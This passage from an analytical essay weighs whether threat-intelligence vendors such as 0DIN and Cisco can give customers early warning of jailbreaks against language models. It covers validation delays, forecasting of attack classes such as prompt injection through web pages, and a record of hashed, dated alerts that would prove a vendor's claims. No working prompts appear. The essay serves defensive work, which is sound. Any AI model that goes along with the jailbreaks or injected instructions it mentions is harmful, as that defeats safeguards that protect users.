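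Checking submissions also takes time. 0DIN's targets allow up to three business days for the summary and two weeks for validation. That adds up to between 17 and 19 days, about as long as the Designer images took to go from 4chan to viral posts on X, though 0DIN may often work faster. The delay is harmless if the finder keeps quiet and nobody else has the technique. But if someone posts the same technique on a forum the next day, the checks that keep false reports out of the feed could use up all the lead time.

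### What can be forecast

Vendors can often forecast a class of attack. By February 2023, Greshake and colleagues could foresee that assistants able to read web pages would encounter malicious instructions there, though not who would write them or when. A vendor could reasonably make similar forecasts about a new product that gives a model access to payments or private files. Such a forecast may be more useful than a list of current jailbreaks to a customer deciding which permissions to grant.

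A vendor can also forecast whether an attack that has begun to spread will spread further. If a prompt has moved from one forum to three others in a week and still works, it will probably reach more people. The vendor should watch products as well as prompts. In the Grok case, a vendor could have warned that X's new editing feature would make an old misuse easier, but it had no good way to predict Musk's post.

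Vendors have no comparable basis for predicting a particular new jailbreak. Its finder may combine familiar methods in a way nobody has tried, and may write the text less than a day before first using it. A bounty programme can buy a jailbreak early, but only after someone has found it. Attackers saving a jailbreak for a stronger model also have no reason to do anything a vendor could observe beforehand.

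Customers buying a threat intelligence feed can reasonably ask for early news of known techniques and advice on which features attract misuse. However, no vendor has shown that it can predict which unknown jailbreaks criminals will use next month.

### A record that would prove the claim

To show that its warnings come early enough, a vendor would have to publish the dates of all its alerts, including those that were not followed by attacks. For each technique, customers would need to know when the vendor learned of it, when it warned them, when it told the developer and when the technique became public. They would also need the dates of the first known malicious use and of mass use, and what the vendor counted as each. The vendor should also list the important attacks it missed, because otherwise it could appear to have an excellent record by sending only a few safe alerts.

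A vendor's record of alerts would also need to be compared with chance. If about 9 percent of techniques spread widely, a vendor that picked 100 techniques at random would be right about nine times. Twenty correct alerts out of 100 would be hard to explain by luck, provided the vendor had chosen the techniques and defined "widely" before the outcomes were known.

The vendor could publish the record without revealing any prompts. On the day it sent an alert, it could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the alert's text. Writing a different text that produces the same code is practically impossible. Once the technique was safe to publish, the vendor could release the alert, and anyone could use the code to confirm that the alert had existed on the earlier date. A trusted outsider, such as CERT/CC, could check the alerts that had to remain secret.

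Neither 0DIN nor Cisco publishes such a record. 0DIN's entry of February 2026 gives dates for disclosure and publication but not for the alert to customers or for misuse, and Cisco's round-ups do not report what later happened to the techniques they cover. GreyNoise comes closest, having published the number of surges it examined, the share that preceded a disclosure and a comparison with chance. But it matched the surges to disclosures after the fact, and its results concern network devices, not language models.
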